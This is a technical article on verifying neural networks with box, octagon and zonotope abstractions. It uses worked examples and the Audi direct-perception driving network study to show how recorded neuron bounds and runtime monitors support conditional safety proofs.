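# Box, octagon and zonotope abstractions of neural networks: precision, cost and the limits of recorded neuron bounds

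## Enclosing neuron values: the box, the octagon and the zonotope

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it might turn the pixel intensities of a photograph into a steering angle, or into a score for each object the photograph might show. Between the input and output are layers of neurons, and each neuron holds a single number that depends on the input. Engineers who put such a network into a car or an aircraft want to know that certain outputs can never occur. Testing cannot establish this because it covers only the inputs that somebody tried. Neural-network verification instead tries to prove statements about whole sets of inputs. One of its main methods is to enclose all the values that a layer's neurons might take in a simple geometric shape, and then reason about the shape.

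Simple shapes take little computation, but they tend to include combinations of neuron values that the network can't produce. The box gives each neuron an interval but doesn't relate neurons to each other. The octagon adds bounds on the sum and difference of every pair of neurons. The zonotope expresses all the neurons in terms of shared unknowns, so neurons that rise and fall together in the network also do so in the shape.

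### Networks, sets of values and soundness

The networks here are feed-forward ReLU networks, in which numbers pass through the layers in order and never loop back. Each layer takes a vector x from the layer before it and first computes an affine map, W·x + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of constants (the biases). It then applies an activation function to each entry separately. ReLU (rectified linear unit) is the function max(0, z), which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. *AI2*, by Gehr, Mirman and colleagues, gives an example with the input (2, 3, 1). One neuron has weights (1, 0, 2) and bias −1, so it computes 2 + 2 − 1 = 3 and outputs 3. A second neuron in the same layer has weights (1, −1, 0) and bias 0, so it computes 2 − 3 = −1 and outputs 0.

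For one input this is plain arithmetic, but a set of inputs can easily be too large to enumerate. Gehr and colleagues consider an image of the digit 8 in which 84 bright pixels can each be brightened by any amount up to full white. With 64-bit numbers, this allows more than 10^1154 images.

The analysis therefore uses an over-approximation, which is a set that contains all the values that can occur and possibly others that never do, called spurious points. The method is based on abstract interpretation, a theory Patrick and Radhia Cousot developed in the 1970s for analysing computer programs. An abstract domain is a family of shapes, such as all boxes, with rules for computing on them. An abstract transformer is the rule for applying one operation of the network to a shape, and is unrelated to the transformer architecture of language models.

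An abstract transformer must be sound, meaning that it never leaves out a value the operation can produce. Write γ(a) for the set of points inside a shape a, and f# for the abstract transformer of an operation f. Then f# is sound if, for every shape a and every point x in γ(a), the point f(x) lies in γ(f#(a)). If the transformer for each layer is sound, applying them in order gives a sound transformer for the whole network. The analyst can therefore enclose the set of inputs in a shape and apply the transformers layer by layer to get a shape that contains every possible output. If this final shape lies entirely inside the region of permitted outputs, the network's output is permitted for every input in the set.

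The converse does not hold. If part of the final shape lies outside the permitted region, the network may produce a forbidden output, or that part may contain only spurious points. The calculation cannot distinguish these cases, so a failed proof does not show that the network is unsafe. The usual next step is to try a tighter shape or search for an actual input that breaks the rule.

### Propagated bounds and recorded bounds

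Bounds on a layer's values can be propagated or recorded. Propagated bounds are computed layer by layer from a set of inputs, as just described, and hold for every input in that set, including those the network has never been run on. Recorded bounds come from running the network on a data set and fitting a shape around the observed neuron values. They are guaranteed to hold only for that data, so a new input may produce values outside them.

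*Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2019) uses separate symbols for the two. S is a set that contains a layer's values for every possible input, and S̃ is a set that contains its values for every input in the training data. In the paper's example, one neuron takes the values 0, 0.1, −0.1 and so on up to 0.6 over the training data, so its recorded interval is [−0.1, 0.6]. S̃ over-approximates the values in the data, but Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that it may leave out values the network can reach on other inputs. Whether a recorded shape is "too large" or "too small" therefore depends on whether it is compared with the values in the data or with all the values the network can reach.

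A proof about the later layers can start from either set. If no point of S leads to a forbidden output, the network is safe for all inputs. If no point of S̃ does, the network is safe as long as its neuron values stay inside S̃. This condition must be checked during operation, for example by a runtime monitor, which runs alongside the network and warns when neuron values leave the recorded set.

It is reasonable to settle for the conditional proof because S is often too loose to prove anything. A set that covers every conceivable input also includes unstructured noise that no camera on a road would produce, and a recorded set can exclude much of that noise.

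The value of a monitor's warning depends on how the recorded set was fitted. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, point out that monitors of this kind count every data point they were built from as familiar. *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns* (2018), which records which neurons are on and off rather than their exact values, concludes from this property that a pattern reported as unseen is always absent from the data. The network's answer may still be right when the monitor gives such a warning.

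The absence of a warning is weaker evidence than a warning, because a loose shape also admits combinations of values that the data never contained. The 2023 tutorial illustrates this with two neurons whose usual values form a slanted ellipse. A new input lands well outside the ellipse, but each of its two values falls within that neuron's normal range, so checking one neuron at a time doesn't flag the input. The example uses statistical ranges, but intervals made from minima and maxima have the same limitation.

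### Three shapes and what they cost

For a layer with d neurons x1, …, xd, a **box** is the set of points that satisfy

l_i ≤ x_i ≤ u_i for every neuron i.

A box over d neurons takes 2d numbers to store, and checking whether a point lies inside takes time proportional to d. Interval arithmetic carries a box through an affine map. To find the largest value of a weighted sum, take the upper end of each neuron with a positive weight and the lower end of each neuron with a negative one. The range computed for each sum is exact when the inputs vary independently, but it can be too wide when they don't. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) gives the example of a tiny network that computes −x and then adds x to it. The output is always zero, but if x lies in [0, 1], a box puts −x in [−1, 0] and doesn't record that it depends on x, so the sum gets the range [−1, 1].

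An **octagon** adds relations between pairs:

±x_i ± x_j ≤ c for every pair of neurons, with a separate constant c for each choice of signs,

along with the interval for each neuron. In two dimensions this gives a polygon with at most eight sides, hence the name. The count is easy to do. There are 2d bounds on single neurons, and each of the d(d − 1)/2 pairs has an upper and a lower bound on its sum and on its difference, which makes 2d(d − 1) more. The total is 2d². For 100 neurons a box needs 200 numbers and an octagon up to 20,000.

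Antoine Miné designed the octagon domain for analysing programs. In *The octagon abstract domain*, Miné (2006) reports that it was key to proving the absence of run-time errors in flight-control software for Airbus planes. The domain represents each variable x_i twice, as x_i and as −x_i, so that every octagon constraint becomes an upper bound on a difference. For example, x_i + x_j ≤ c becomes x_i − (−x_j) ≤ c. The constants for d variables fit into one 2d × 2d matrix, so memory grows with the square of the number of variables.

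In the worst case, the computation time for octagons grows with the cube of the number of neurons, so doubling the neurons multiplies the time by about eight. The growth is cubic because constraints imply one another. For example, x − y ≤ 1 and y − z ≤ 2 together imply x − z ≤ 3. To compare two octagons, or to find the tightest octagon around both, the analyst first has to make all such implied bounds explicit. The procedure closely resembles the standard algorithm for finding the shortest route between every pair of towns on a map, with an added step that combines the bounds on two single variables into a bound on their sum.

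To apply the domain to whole programs, Miné used a strategy called packing, which relates only selected variables to one another. In practice, this reduced the computation required to linear in the size of the program.

Fitting an octagon to recorded points is much simpler. The largest and smallest values of every sum and difference in the data define the smallest octagon around those points. Checking later whether a point lies inside takes longer than it does for a box. *Outside the Box* (2019), a study of monitors, notes that the time for this check grows linearly with the number of neurons for boxes and quadratically for octagons.

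Propagating an octagon through an affine map is easy when the inputs form a box. The sum or difference of two outputs is then a weighted sum of independent inputs, and interval arithmetic finds its exact range. *Static analysis of ReLU neural networks with tropical polyhedra* (2021) gives formulas for the tightest octagon on this basis. One of the paper's maps sends (x1, x2) to y1 = 0.9·x1 + 1.1·x2 and y2 = 1.1·x1 − 0.9·x2. If both inputs range over [−1, 1], the sum y1 + y2 never exceeds 2.2, because it equals 2·x1 + 0.2·x2. The octagon includes that bound, while a box around the outputs would allow the sum to reach 4, since each output ranges over [−2, 2].

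A **zonotope** is built from noise symbols, unknowns ε_1, …, ε_m that each lie between −1 and 1. It is the set of all points

x = c + M·ε,

where c is the centre and M a matrix with one row per neuron and one column per noise symbol. Two neurons with non-zero entries in the same column share that unknown, and so move together. In Albarghouthi's network, x in [0, 1] becomes 0.5 + 0.5·ε_1, then −x is −0.5 − 0.5·ε_1, and the sum is exactly zero. To read off the range of a single neuron, one starts from its centre value and adds or subtracts the absolute values of all the entries in its row.

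Zonotopes do best on affine maps. The map W·x + b turns the centre into W·c + b and the matrix into W·M. *Abstract Interpretation of Fixpoint Iterators with Applications to Neural Networks* (2021) sets out this rule in its review of the domain. The result is exact, so the map introduces no spurious points. ReLU is not affine and usually loses some precision. It can also add a noise symbol for each neuron that might be positive or negative. A zonotope over d neurons with m noise symbols takes d·(m + 1) numbers to store. A layer of 100 neurons with 100 noise symbols therefore takes 10,100, about half as many as the octagon, but m tends to grow with depth. Albarghouthi mentions that practitioners drop some of the symbols during the analysis to keep it fast.

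Zonotopes are less convenient for checking what lies inside them. A point is inside if some values of the noise symbols produce it. Finding such values is a linear program (LP), a problem of maximising a linear quantity, or here just finding any solution, under linear constraints. Checking whether one zonotope lies inside another is harder. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) reuses parts of one proof in another, which requires constant checks of whether one shape lies inside another, so it lists a fast inclusion check among its requirements for a shape.

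All three shapes are special cases of the convex **polyhedron**, the set of points that satisfy a finite list of linear inequalities A·x ≤ b. Polyhedra can relate any number of neurons with any coefficients, but finding the range of one neuron requires solving a linear program. According to Miné's *The Octagon Abstract Domain*, the memory needed for polyhedron analysis is in practice exponential in the number of variables, while interval analysis needs only linear memory.

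*Shared Certificates* calls one domain more precise than another if it can express every shape in the other. By that definition, octagons and zonotopes are both more precise than boxes; a box is a zonotope in which every neuron has its own noise symbol. Between octagons and zonotopes, neither is more precise, and which encloses a set more tightly depends on the set. An octagon can be asymmetric, whereas a zonotope is always symmetric about its centre. But a zonotope can have sides at any slope and can relate three or more neurons at once, which an octagon's bounds on pairs of neurons cannot do in general.

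### Four points and one property

Gehr and colleagues illustrate the differences with four points in the plane, X = {(0, 1), (1, 1), (1, 3), (2, 2)}, and an affine map whose first output is y1 = 2·x1 − x2. The property to prove is y1 ≥ −2, which holds because the four points give y1 the values −1, 1, −1 and 2.

The smallest box is 0 ≤ x1 ≤ 2, 1 ≤ x2 ≤ 3. It contains nine points with whole-number coordinates, five of them spurious. Interval arithmetic bounds y1 between 2·0 − 3 = −3 and 2·2 − 1 = 3. The proof fails with the box because the box includes the corner (0, 3), which is not in X and where y1 equals −3.

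The zonotope in the paper has three noise symbols:

x1 = 2·0.5 + 0.5·ε_1 + 0.5·ε_2, x2 = 2 + 0.5·ε_1 + 0.5·ε_3.

Both coordinates contain ε_1, so they tend to rise together. Substituting into the map gives y1 = 0.5·ε_1 + ε_2 − 0.5·ε_3, which ranges over [−2, 2], so the proof succeeds. This zonotope is a hexagon, formed by adding the constraints −2 ≤ x1 − x2 ≤ 0 to the box. They cut off the troublesome corner (0, 3) and the opposite corner (2, 1), leaving seven whole-number points.

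The paper has no octagon, but the tightest one is easy to work out. Over the four points the difference x1 − x2 takes the values −1, 0, −2 and 0, and the sum x1 + x2 takes the values 1, 2, 4 and 4. The octagon is therefore

0 ≤ x1 ≤ 2, 1 ≤ x2 ≤ 3, −2 ≤ x1 − x2 ≤ 0, 1 ≤ x1 + x2 ≤ 4.

The bounds on the difference exclude (0, 3) and (2, 1) from the nine points in the box, and the upper bound on the sum excludes (2, 3), leaving six. The output y1 equals x1 + (x1 − x2). The first term lies in [0, 2] and the second in [−2, 0], so y1 lies in [−2, 2]. No tighter range is possible, because the octagon contains (0, 2) and (2, 2), where y1 equals −2 and 2.

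The paper's polyhedron is the four-sided figure whose corners are the points of X. It contains only one spurious whole-number point, (1, 2), and gives y1 its true range.

| Shape | Whole-number points inside | Area | Range of y1 | Proves y1 ≥ −2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box | 9 | 4 | [−3, 3] | no |
| Zonotope | 7 | 3 | [−2, 2] | yes |
| Octagon | 6 | 2.5 | [−2, 2] | yes |
| Polyhedron | 5 | 2 | [−1, 2] | yes |

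The octagon is smaller than the zonotope here, but it lets an analyst prove no more about y1. The corner it cuts off, (2, 3), was not an obstacle because y1 equals 1 there. Although a shape's size affects what an analyst can prove, a smaller shape does not always let them prove more.

The octagon's entry in the table also depends on how one computes it. Miné gives exact rules only for assignments that set a variable to a constant range or to plus or minus another variable, possibly shifted. The coefficient 2 in y1 = 2·x1 − x2 already rules these out. For such cases, the 2006 article offers three rules. The fastest falls back on intervals and returns [−3, 3]. A more precise rule uses intervals to bound y1 plus or minus each older variable. It gives y1 + x2 ≥ 0 and y1 − x1 ≥ −3; adding these to the octagon's own x1 − x2 ≥ −2 gives 2·y1 ≥ −5, so y1 ≥ −2.5, which is still too weak for the proof.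 The most precise rule converts the octagon into a polyhedron and back, gives −2, and takes exponential time in the worst case. An analyst who wants only the range of y1 can avoid this by solving two linear programs, one for each end. But the cubic time usually quoted for octagons is not enough to guarantee the best possible answer at every affine layer.

In *Analyzing the Analyzers*, Zheng and Yao (2026) counted spurious points on a larger scale. They took 2,006 formulas from two program-analysis tools, computed the tightest shape of each kind around the solutions, and measured what share of the points inside were solutions. (In the four-point example, that share is 4/9 for the box and 4/6 for the octagon.) The average share was 76.1% for intervals, 76.6% for intervals with bounds on differences, and 77.2% for full octagons. Octagons took about 12 times as long on average, including the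 time for counting. These results suggest that tracking relations between variables is not always worth the extra time.

The result may not fully carry over to neurons. The formulas describe machine integers, which wrap round to zero when they grow too large, and wrapping weakens bounds on sums. In Zheng and Yao's small example, which uses numbers from 0 to 7, intervals admit 22 spurious points and the octagon admits 13. Six of those 13 are admitted only because a sum such as 5 + 5 wraps round to 2 and so satisfies the bound. In ordinary arithmetic the octagon would admit seven. Neuron values do not wrap, and neurons in one layer depend on the same inputs, so a relational shape has more relationships to capture.

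Suppose the four points are the recorded values of two neurons over a small data set, and y1 is an output of the next layer. The range [−2, 2] for y1 is then guaranteed only while the neuron values stay inside the recorded shape. Suppose a new input produces (0, 3), for which y1 is −3. Each value lies within its neuron's recorded range, so a monitor that uses the box gives no warning. A monitor that uses the octagon does give one, because x1 − x2 is −3, below the recorded minimum of −2. The recorded range of the difference is enough to prove the range of y1 and to trigger the warning, so the bounds on the sum are not needed here.

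## The Audi driving network for which minima and maxima were not enough

The recorded set S̃ comes from a study of a driving network that Audi developed. The network takes a camera image and outputs the car's next waypoint and the orientation the car should have. Engineers call this design direct perception, because the network goes straight from the image to numbers a controller can use, without first locating vehicles and lane markings as a conventional system would. Audi's network runs alongside another system as a hot standby, ready to take over.

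Cheng and colleagues wanted to prove statements such as "the network never suggests steering far to the left when the road bends to the right", and they proved this one under certain conditions. They found that a box around the recorded neuron values was often too loose for meaningful proofs, and in some cases they also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons. Audi funded part of the work and employed one of the four authors.

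### Why the whole network was out of reach

A proof needs a mathematical description of the inputs it covers. A constraint such as "a pixel's brightness lies between 0 and 1" is easy to write, but nobody knows how to write "the road bends to the right" as constraints on pixels. Pictures of right-hand bends differ in weather, light and traffic, so a pixel that is dark in one may be bright in another.

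Size is also a problem, because a direct perception network can take images with millions of pixels. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) had applied exact verification to much smaller networks, which predicted highway manoeuvres from 84 numbers about the car, its neighbours and the road. The researchers computed the highest speed at which each network could suggest moving left while another vehicle was there. This took 5.4 seconds for the smallest network and 3.7 hours for one labelled 4×50. For the 4×60 network, the solver ran out of time before finding the maximum, but it proved in about three hours that the speed never exceeds 3 metres per second.

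### Recognising the bend from a late layer

The Audi study uses a small classifier to identify bends to the right, rather than describing them in pixels. People label a set of images according to whether the road bends to the right, and the engineers train the classifier on these labels. The classifier's inputs are the neuron values in layer l, one of the driving network's last layers, and not the image itself. Cheng and colleagues call this classifier an **input property characterizer**.

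In the paper's illustration, layer 17 has five neurons, whose values feed both the characterizer and the rest of the driving network. The engineers can ask whether any five values make the characterizer output "right bend" while the rest of the network outputs "far left". This question doesn't involve the pixels or the first 16 layers. The forbidden output must be expressed as a set of linear inequalities that all hold at once, such as a limit on how far left the waypoint lies.

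Cheng and colleagues give this search to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs (MILPs), which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. The last layers of the Audi network contain only ReLU and batch normalisation, and after training the latter is just an affine map. A ReLU neuron y = max(0, z), with z between a negative number p and a positive number q, can be written exactly with one extra variable a that is either 0 or 1:

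y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ q·a, y ≤ z − p·(1 − a).

The constraints force y to equal z when a is 1 and zero when a is 0. The solver can therefore represent the last layers without adding spurious points, and any looseness comes from the set of layer-l values the search starts from.

### Two lemmas and a conditional proof

Lemma 1 of the study considers every possible list of real numbers for layer l. If no list makes both the characterizer output "right bend" and the later layers output "far left", the network is safe on all right-hand bends, because every image produces one of these lists at layer l. But the lists also include values that no image could produce, so this proof will often fail.

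Lemma 2 has the same conclusion but replaces "every possible list" with the smaller set S, which contains the layer's values for every possible input.

If S is still too loose, the study uses S̃ instead. Neither lemma covers this step, so the proof holds only while the layer's values stay inside S̃, which the runtime monitor checks for each image. Proving a guarantee under an assumption like this is called assume-guarantee reasoning.

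| Starting set at layer l | Where it comes from | Right-hand bends the proof covers |
|---|---|---|
| All lists of real numbers (Lemma 1) | no analysis needed | all |
| S (Lemma 2) | bounds propagated from all possible inputs | all |
| S̃ | values recorded over the training images | those whose layer-l values lie in S̃ |

The 2023 tutorial by Cheng and colleagues adds a small margin to both ends of each recorded interval. A wider margin means fewer warnings on the road, but it makes the proof harder because the solver has a larger set to search.

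Cheng and colleagues argue that engineers should monitor these values even if the values prove nothing. Neurons in late layers represent high-level features of the scene, so an unusually high or low value suggests that the training data were incomplete or that the car has left the conditions it was designed for.

When the monitor gives a warning, the proof doesn't apply to that image. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025) instead measures how likely a proof's assumptions are to hold when a vision system is used in a new environment, and weakens the safety guarantee accordingly.

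### Errors the monitor cannot catch

All three rows of the table also assume that the characterizer is always right. Cheng and colleagues require it to classify every training image correctly, and then assume that it classifies all other images correctly too. They recognise that this assumption may be false and work out how much of the proof still holds if it is.

The guarantee is weakened when the characterizer misses a right-hand bend, because the solver never examined what the network does there. If γ is the probability that an image shows a right-hand bend the characterizer misses, the safety claim holds with probability 1 − γ, provided that any right-hand bends missed in the characterizer's own training data lead to safe outputs. Reporting a bend where there is none doesn't weaken the guarantee. It only makes the solver examine extra cases, one of which might cause the proof to fail.

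The figure 1 − γ can be misleadingly high, because γ is a share of all images. Suppose 30% of images show a right-hand bend and the characterizer misses one in fifty of those. Then γ is 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.006, and the claim holds with probability 99.4%. But the proof covers only 98% of the images that matter here, those showing a right-hand bend.

The monitor can't detect these misses, since the neuron values may lie well inside S̃. The characterizer also shares all its early layers with the driving network. If those layers make a right-hand bend look like a straight road, the characterizer will probably miss the bend and the network may steer wrongly on the same image. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a research agenda that gives runtime monitors a similar role, says more generally that a monitor is only valid if the representations it observes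 are correct.

A separate recogniser would be more independent. *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) proposes "specification networks" that take the image itself as input. For example, one network recognises stop signs, and the property to prove is that the driving network slows down whenever the recogniser detects one. The paper recommends training the recogniser on different data from the driving network, to avoid systematic errors. However, the verifier then has to analyse both networks from the pixels onwards, which the Audi method was designed to avoid.

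### What could and could not be proved

The recorded values came from images of one segment of the German A9 motorway, taken in varying weather and from different lanes. Using these values, and under the conditions above, Cheng and colleagues proved that the network can't suggest steering far left when the road bends right. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead when the road bends right. They suspect the main reason is an inherent limitation of the network.

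The study doesn't show whether the network or the recorded set caused the proof to fail. It reports no real image of a right-hand bend for which the network steers straight, so spurious points in S̃ may be the only cause.

The 2017 study gives reason to take the suspicion seriously. Networks trained on the same data differed in the highest leftward speed they could suggest, from about 0.5 to 2.1, so one network may satisfy a property that another violates. But the unproved property is also much more sensitive to a loose set. The correct output for a gentle bend is close to straight ahead, so a few spurious points may cross the boundary, while reaching "far left" takes a much larger error.

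For some properties the method failed earlier, at the characterizer. When Cheng and colleagues tried to recognise traffic in adjacent lanes from the late layers, the characterizer did little better than chance. They explain this with the information bottleneck, the theory that a network reducing a large input to a small output discards information unrelated to that output. Using a later layer therefore makes the verification problem smaller but leaves fewer properties that a characterizer can recognise.

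### Why the box was too loose

The study briefly reports that recording only each neuron's minimum and maximum was commonly not enough for meaningful verification, because "boxed abstraction can lead to huge over-approximation". Inside a box, the solver can combine one neuron's high value from one image with another neuron's low value from a different image.

In some cases, Cheng and colleagues therefore also recorded the minimum and maximum difference between each neuron and the next one in the layer. For the five neurons in the illustration, this gives four differences, from n2 − n1 to n5 − n4. The resulting shape is between a box and an octagon, because it has no bounds on sums or on differences between non-adjacent neurons. These adjacent-difference constraints are linear, so they fit directly into the MILP. They also take little computation to monitor, because common machine-learning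 software computes all the differences in a single instruction.

The paper doesn't report how much the differences shrank the set, or which proofs succeeded only with them. It is good evidence that a plain box can be too loose for a real driving network, but much weaker evidence of how much adding the differences helps.

The group's own software already supported octagons, a fuller relational shape. The Audi study used a variant of the open-source toolbox described in *nn-dependability-kit* (Cheng, Huang and Nührenberg, 2018). The toolbox propagates bounds through the network before the exact solver starts, and its developers had extended this step from intervals to octagons. Tighter bounds can shorten the exact search. For instance, if they show that a ReLU neuron's input never changes sign, the neuron needs no 0-or-1 variable. The paper does not compare intervals with octagons.

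The toolbox's verification function takes a minimum and maximum for each input, any further linear constraints on the inputs, and the forbidden output. Recorded ranges and recorded differences both fit this format. The paper's example is a network that selects which vehicle an adaptive cruise control should follow. The network has a fixed number of slots for detected vehicles, and the toolbox checks that it never selects an empty one. This check needs no characterizer, because "slots 9 and 10 are empty" is easy to write as a constraint. A proprietary version of the toolbox was used to examine Audi's highway component, which was built for level-3 automation, where the car drives itself but a person must be ready to take over.

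### Looseness that no shape can remove

Cheng and colleagues also argue that static analysis of a deep perception network, whether with boxes, octagons or zonotopes, will struggle to achieve anything useful if it starts from the pixels and lets each one take any value. In their experience, such a verification always ends with counterexamples, such as images without any texture, which experts reject because they are so far from anything a car's camera would see.

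Changing the shape can't solve this problem. If every pixel may take any value, a textureless image is a valid input, and even an exact analysis would have to include the neuron values it produces. This looseness comes from the choice of input set, and the study reduces it by starting from recorded values. It then uses differences between neurons to reduce the remaining looseness, which comes from the shape around those values.

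### Later proofs from late-layer sets

Later studies also start at a late layer, but several still use plain boxes. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, worked with a one-tenth-scale model car that followed a track by camera. They recorded the minimum and maximum of each neuron just after the convolutional layers, added a margin, and verified only the layers from there to the single output. They then let the car drive, and whenever an image produced values outside the box, they enlarged it and verified the network again.

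Reusing parts of the old proof cut the time for this second verification to between 0.16% and 5.27% of the original in four cases. The properties still held on the enlarged boxes, so a plain box was enough for this network, which had one output and a single track to follow.

The paper also gives a small example of how much precision a propagated box can lose. Two inputs range from −1 to 1.1 and pass through two ReLU layers. Interval arithmetic gives the final neuron an upper bound of 12.4, while a MILP lowers the bound to 6.2. The interval bound is too high because it assumes that two neurons reach their maxima together, but those maxima require opposite inputs.

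Many small boxes can also replace one large box. Cheng (2019), in *Towards Robust Direct Perception Networks for Automated Driving*, trains a lane-finding network with a small box around each training image's late-layer values. If training succeeds completely, the output stays within a set tolerance of the correct answer for any new image whose values fall inside one of these boxes. The guarantee excludes the spaces between the boxes, so the proof no longer has to cover arbitrary mixtures of values from different images.

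Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024), in *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, take a similar approach to image classifiers. One property they check is that whenever a classifier outputs "truck", its internal representation of the image matches "wheels" more strongly than "ears". They measure these concepts with CLIP, a model trained to match images with captions, so they don't need to label images for each concept. For a classifier with 512 values in a late layer, they record a box for each class, and also try splitting a class's images into groups, each with a smaller box. A single affine map follows that layer, so checking a property takes a few seconds.

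Mangal and colleagues also applied the method to CLIP itself, with a box centred on a class's average for each value. Every property they tested had a counterexample, even when the box extended only a quarter of a standard deviation to either side. The violations grew from about 0.3 at that size to about 6 at two standard deviations. They suggest that either CLIP has a problem or the box admits too much.

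The second explanation is plausible in 512 dimensions. If the values are roughly normally distributed, only about one in five falls within a quarter of a standard deviation of its average, so hardly any real image would have all 512 inside the box. Yet the box contains violations. Over a box with half-widths r_i, a weighted sum with weights w_i can exceed its value at the centre by Σ|w_i|·r_i, because every coordinate can move in the direction that increases the sum at once. Hundreds of small deviations then add up to a large one that may never occur in a real image.

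A tighter shape becomes practical in fewer dimensions. In *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles*, Parameshwaran and Wang (2025) use a separate network, an autoencoder, to compress each simulated driving image into eight numbers. They group the images by steering action and, for each group, take the convex hull of sampled points, the smallest convex shape that contains them. A decoder turns points in this shape back into images for the driving network, and a verifier analyses both networks together.

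One of their properties, which closely resembles Audi's, is that the network must never steer left on images that correspond to steering right. Both driving networks satisfied it on clean images, and each proof took less than a second. One, a ResNet18, still satisfied it when brightness varied between 60% and 140% of the original, but not between 50% and 150%. These proofs cover only images that the decoder can generate, so their relevance to real roads depends on how faithfully the decoder reproduces camera images. The approach also relies on the small number of dimensions, because the number of faces of a convex hull around n points in d dimensions can grow roughly as n^(d/2). This growth rules it out for a layer with hundreds of neurons.

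*Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026) removes the need to record the starting set. It splits a robot's controller into a large model that interprets images and instructions, and a small network that chooses the action. The large model passes between 12 and 128 numbers to the small network. A tanh function keeps each number between −1 and 1, so no monitor has to check that they stay inside this box. The small network must be safe for every combination of these numbers, so a misreading by the large model can't invalidate the result.

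The verifier certifies most of the small network's input space with a probabilistic guarantee, and a runtime safeguard replaces unsafe actions in the rest. The robots had no safety violations in the experiments. But the safety rules must refer to simple measurements that the small network receives directly, such as laser distances or the robot's position. Audi's property depends on the shape of the road in a camera image, so verifying it would still need something like a characterizer.

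## What recording differences between adjacent neurons adds

Cheng and colleagues did not report how much the recorded differences tightened the box for the Audi network, but a small calculation with invented neuron values illustrates how such constraints can tighten a box.

### From two neurons to five

Suppose two neurons, n1 and n2, each range over [0, 1] in the data and never differ by more than 0.1. The box is the unit square, with area 1. The constraint −0.1 ≤ n2 − n1 ≤ 0.1 keeps only a band along the diagonal. It cuts off two right-angled triangles with legs of length 0.9, which leaves an area of 1 − 0.9² = 0.19.

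How much this helps a proof depends on what the later layers compute. If an output is n2 − n1, its range shrinks from [−1, 1] to [−0.1, 0.1]. If the output is n1 + n2, its range stays at [0, 2], because the band still contains (0, 0) and (1, 1). No recorded set could narrow that range much, because the data themselves come close to both ends. For example, when n1 is 0 in the data, n2 is at most 0.1, so the sum is also at most 0.1. Other outputs fall between these cases, such as n2 − 0.5·n1, whose range shrinks from [−0.5, 1] to [−0.05, 0.55].

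Now take five such neurons, with each one within 0.1 of the next. Once n1 has a value, each later neuron must lie in a window of width 0.2 around the neuron before it. The volume therefore falls from 1 to at most 0.2⁴ = 0.0016. (The exact figure is about 0.0014, because some windows stick out of the box.)

The four constraints still allow the point (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), so they limit n5 − n1 only to ±0.4, even if it stays within ±0.1 in the data. If all five neurons stay within 0.1 of one another in the data, recording all ten pairwise differences would tighten this limit to ±0.1 and cut the volume to about 0.0005.

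### Slack adds up along the chain

The general rule follows from adding the constraints. Let a_k and b_k be the recorded minimum and maximum of n_(k+1) − n_k. When one adds the differences from neuron i to neuron j, everything between them cancels:

a_i + … + a_(j−1) ≤ n_j − n_i ≤ b_i + … + b_(j−1).

The widths of the recorded intervals add up in the same way, so every link makes the bound looser. The box gives a second bound, l_j − u_i ≤ n_j − n_i ≤ u_j − l_i, which doesn't depend on how far apart neurons i and j are. In the recorded set, the tighter of the two bounds applies.

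A box with bounds on differences belongs to a family of shapes that Miné developed before the octagon, in *A New Numerical Abstract Domain Based on Difference-Bound Matrices*. The family allows constraints of the forms x − y ≤ c and ±x ≤ c. As with the octagon, the tightest bound on a difference is the length of the shortest path between two nodes in a graph. The nodes are the variables, the edge lengths are the recorded bounds, and Miné adds a node for zero to represent the bounds on single variables. Some image in the data attains each recorded bound, so no detour can tighten it. That leaves only two paths to compare, one along the chain of adjacent neurons and one through zero.

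In a layer of 84 neurons, the chain allows a difference of 83 × 0.1 = 8.3 between the first and last neurons. The box already limits that difference to 1, so the chain adds nothing. The same is true of any two neurons ten or more places apart. Only 711 of the layer's 3,486 pairs, about a fifth, are closer than that.

The chain removes almost all of the box's corners. *Prioritizing Corners in OoD Detectors via Symbolic String Manipulation* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2022) studies these corners as a weakness of box monitors. A box over d neurons has 2^d corners, one for each way of setting every neuron near its minimum or maximum. The paper calls a corner unsupported if no training image produces values there. A box monitor accepts inputs in unsupported corners, although nobody knows what the network will do with them.

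A box over 84 neurons has about 2 × 10^25 corners, and a million training images can support at most a million of them. In the example, adjacent-difference constraints leave only two of these corners, one with all neurons near 0 and one with all near 1. But the constraints still allow the first neuron to be 0 and the last 74 to be 1 if the values rise gradually in between.

Cheng, Wu and colleagues leave the box as it is and change the network. They look for unsupported corners far from all training data, and retrain the layers after the monitored one to give low confidence there. In their experiments on digits and traffic signs, the original networks were overconfident in such corners. This method suits a classifier, but a network that outputs a waypoint has no class confidences to lower.

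### When adjacent differences miss the relation

**Opposite movement.** If n2 falls as n1 rises, so that n1 + n2 stays between 0.9 and 1.1, the difference still ranges over almost all of [−1, 1], so recording it excludes almost no pairs of values. Recording the sum would cut the area of possible pairs to 0.19, as recording the difference did for neurons that move together.

Recording differences can add little when neurons have different scales. Suppose n1 ranges over [0, 1] and n2 is always ten times n1. The data lie on a line, and the recorded difference n2 − n1 ranges over [0, 9]. This constraint cuts only two small triangles from the 1 by 10 box, leaving 9 of its 10 units of area. Dividing each neuron's value by the width of its recorded range before taking differences would reduce the region to the line.

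If n1 and n50 move together but the neurons between them don't, no difference between adjacent neurons captures the relation. This can easily happen in a dense layer, where every neuron receives every value from the previous layer, because the order of the neurons is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, doesn't change the function the network computes. The order comes from the random weights at the start of training. Convolutional layers are different, since neighbours in the list may correspond to neighbouring places in the image.

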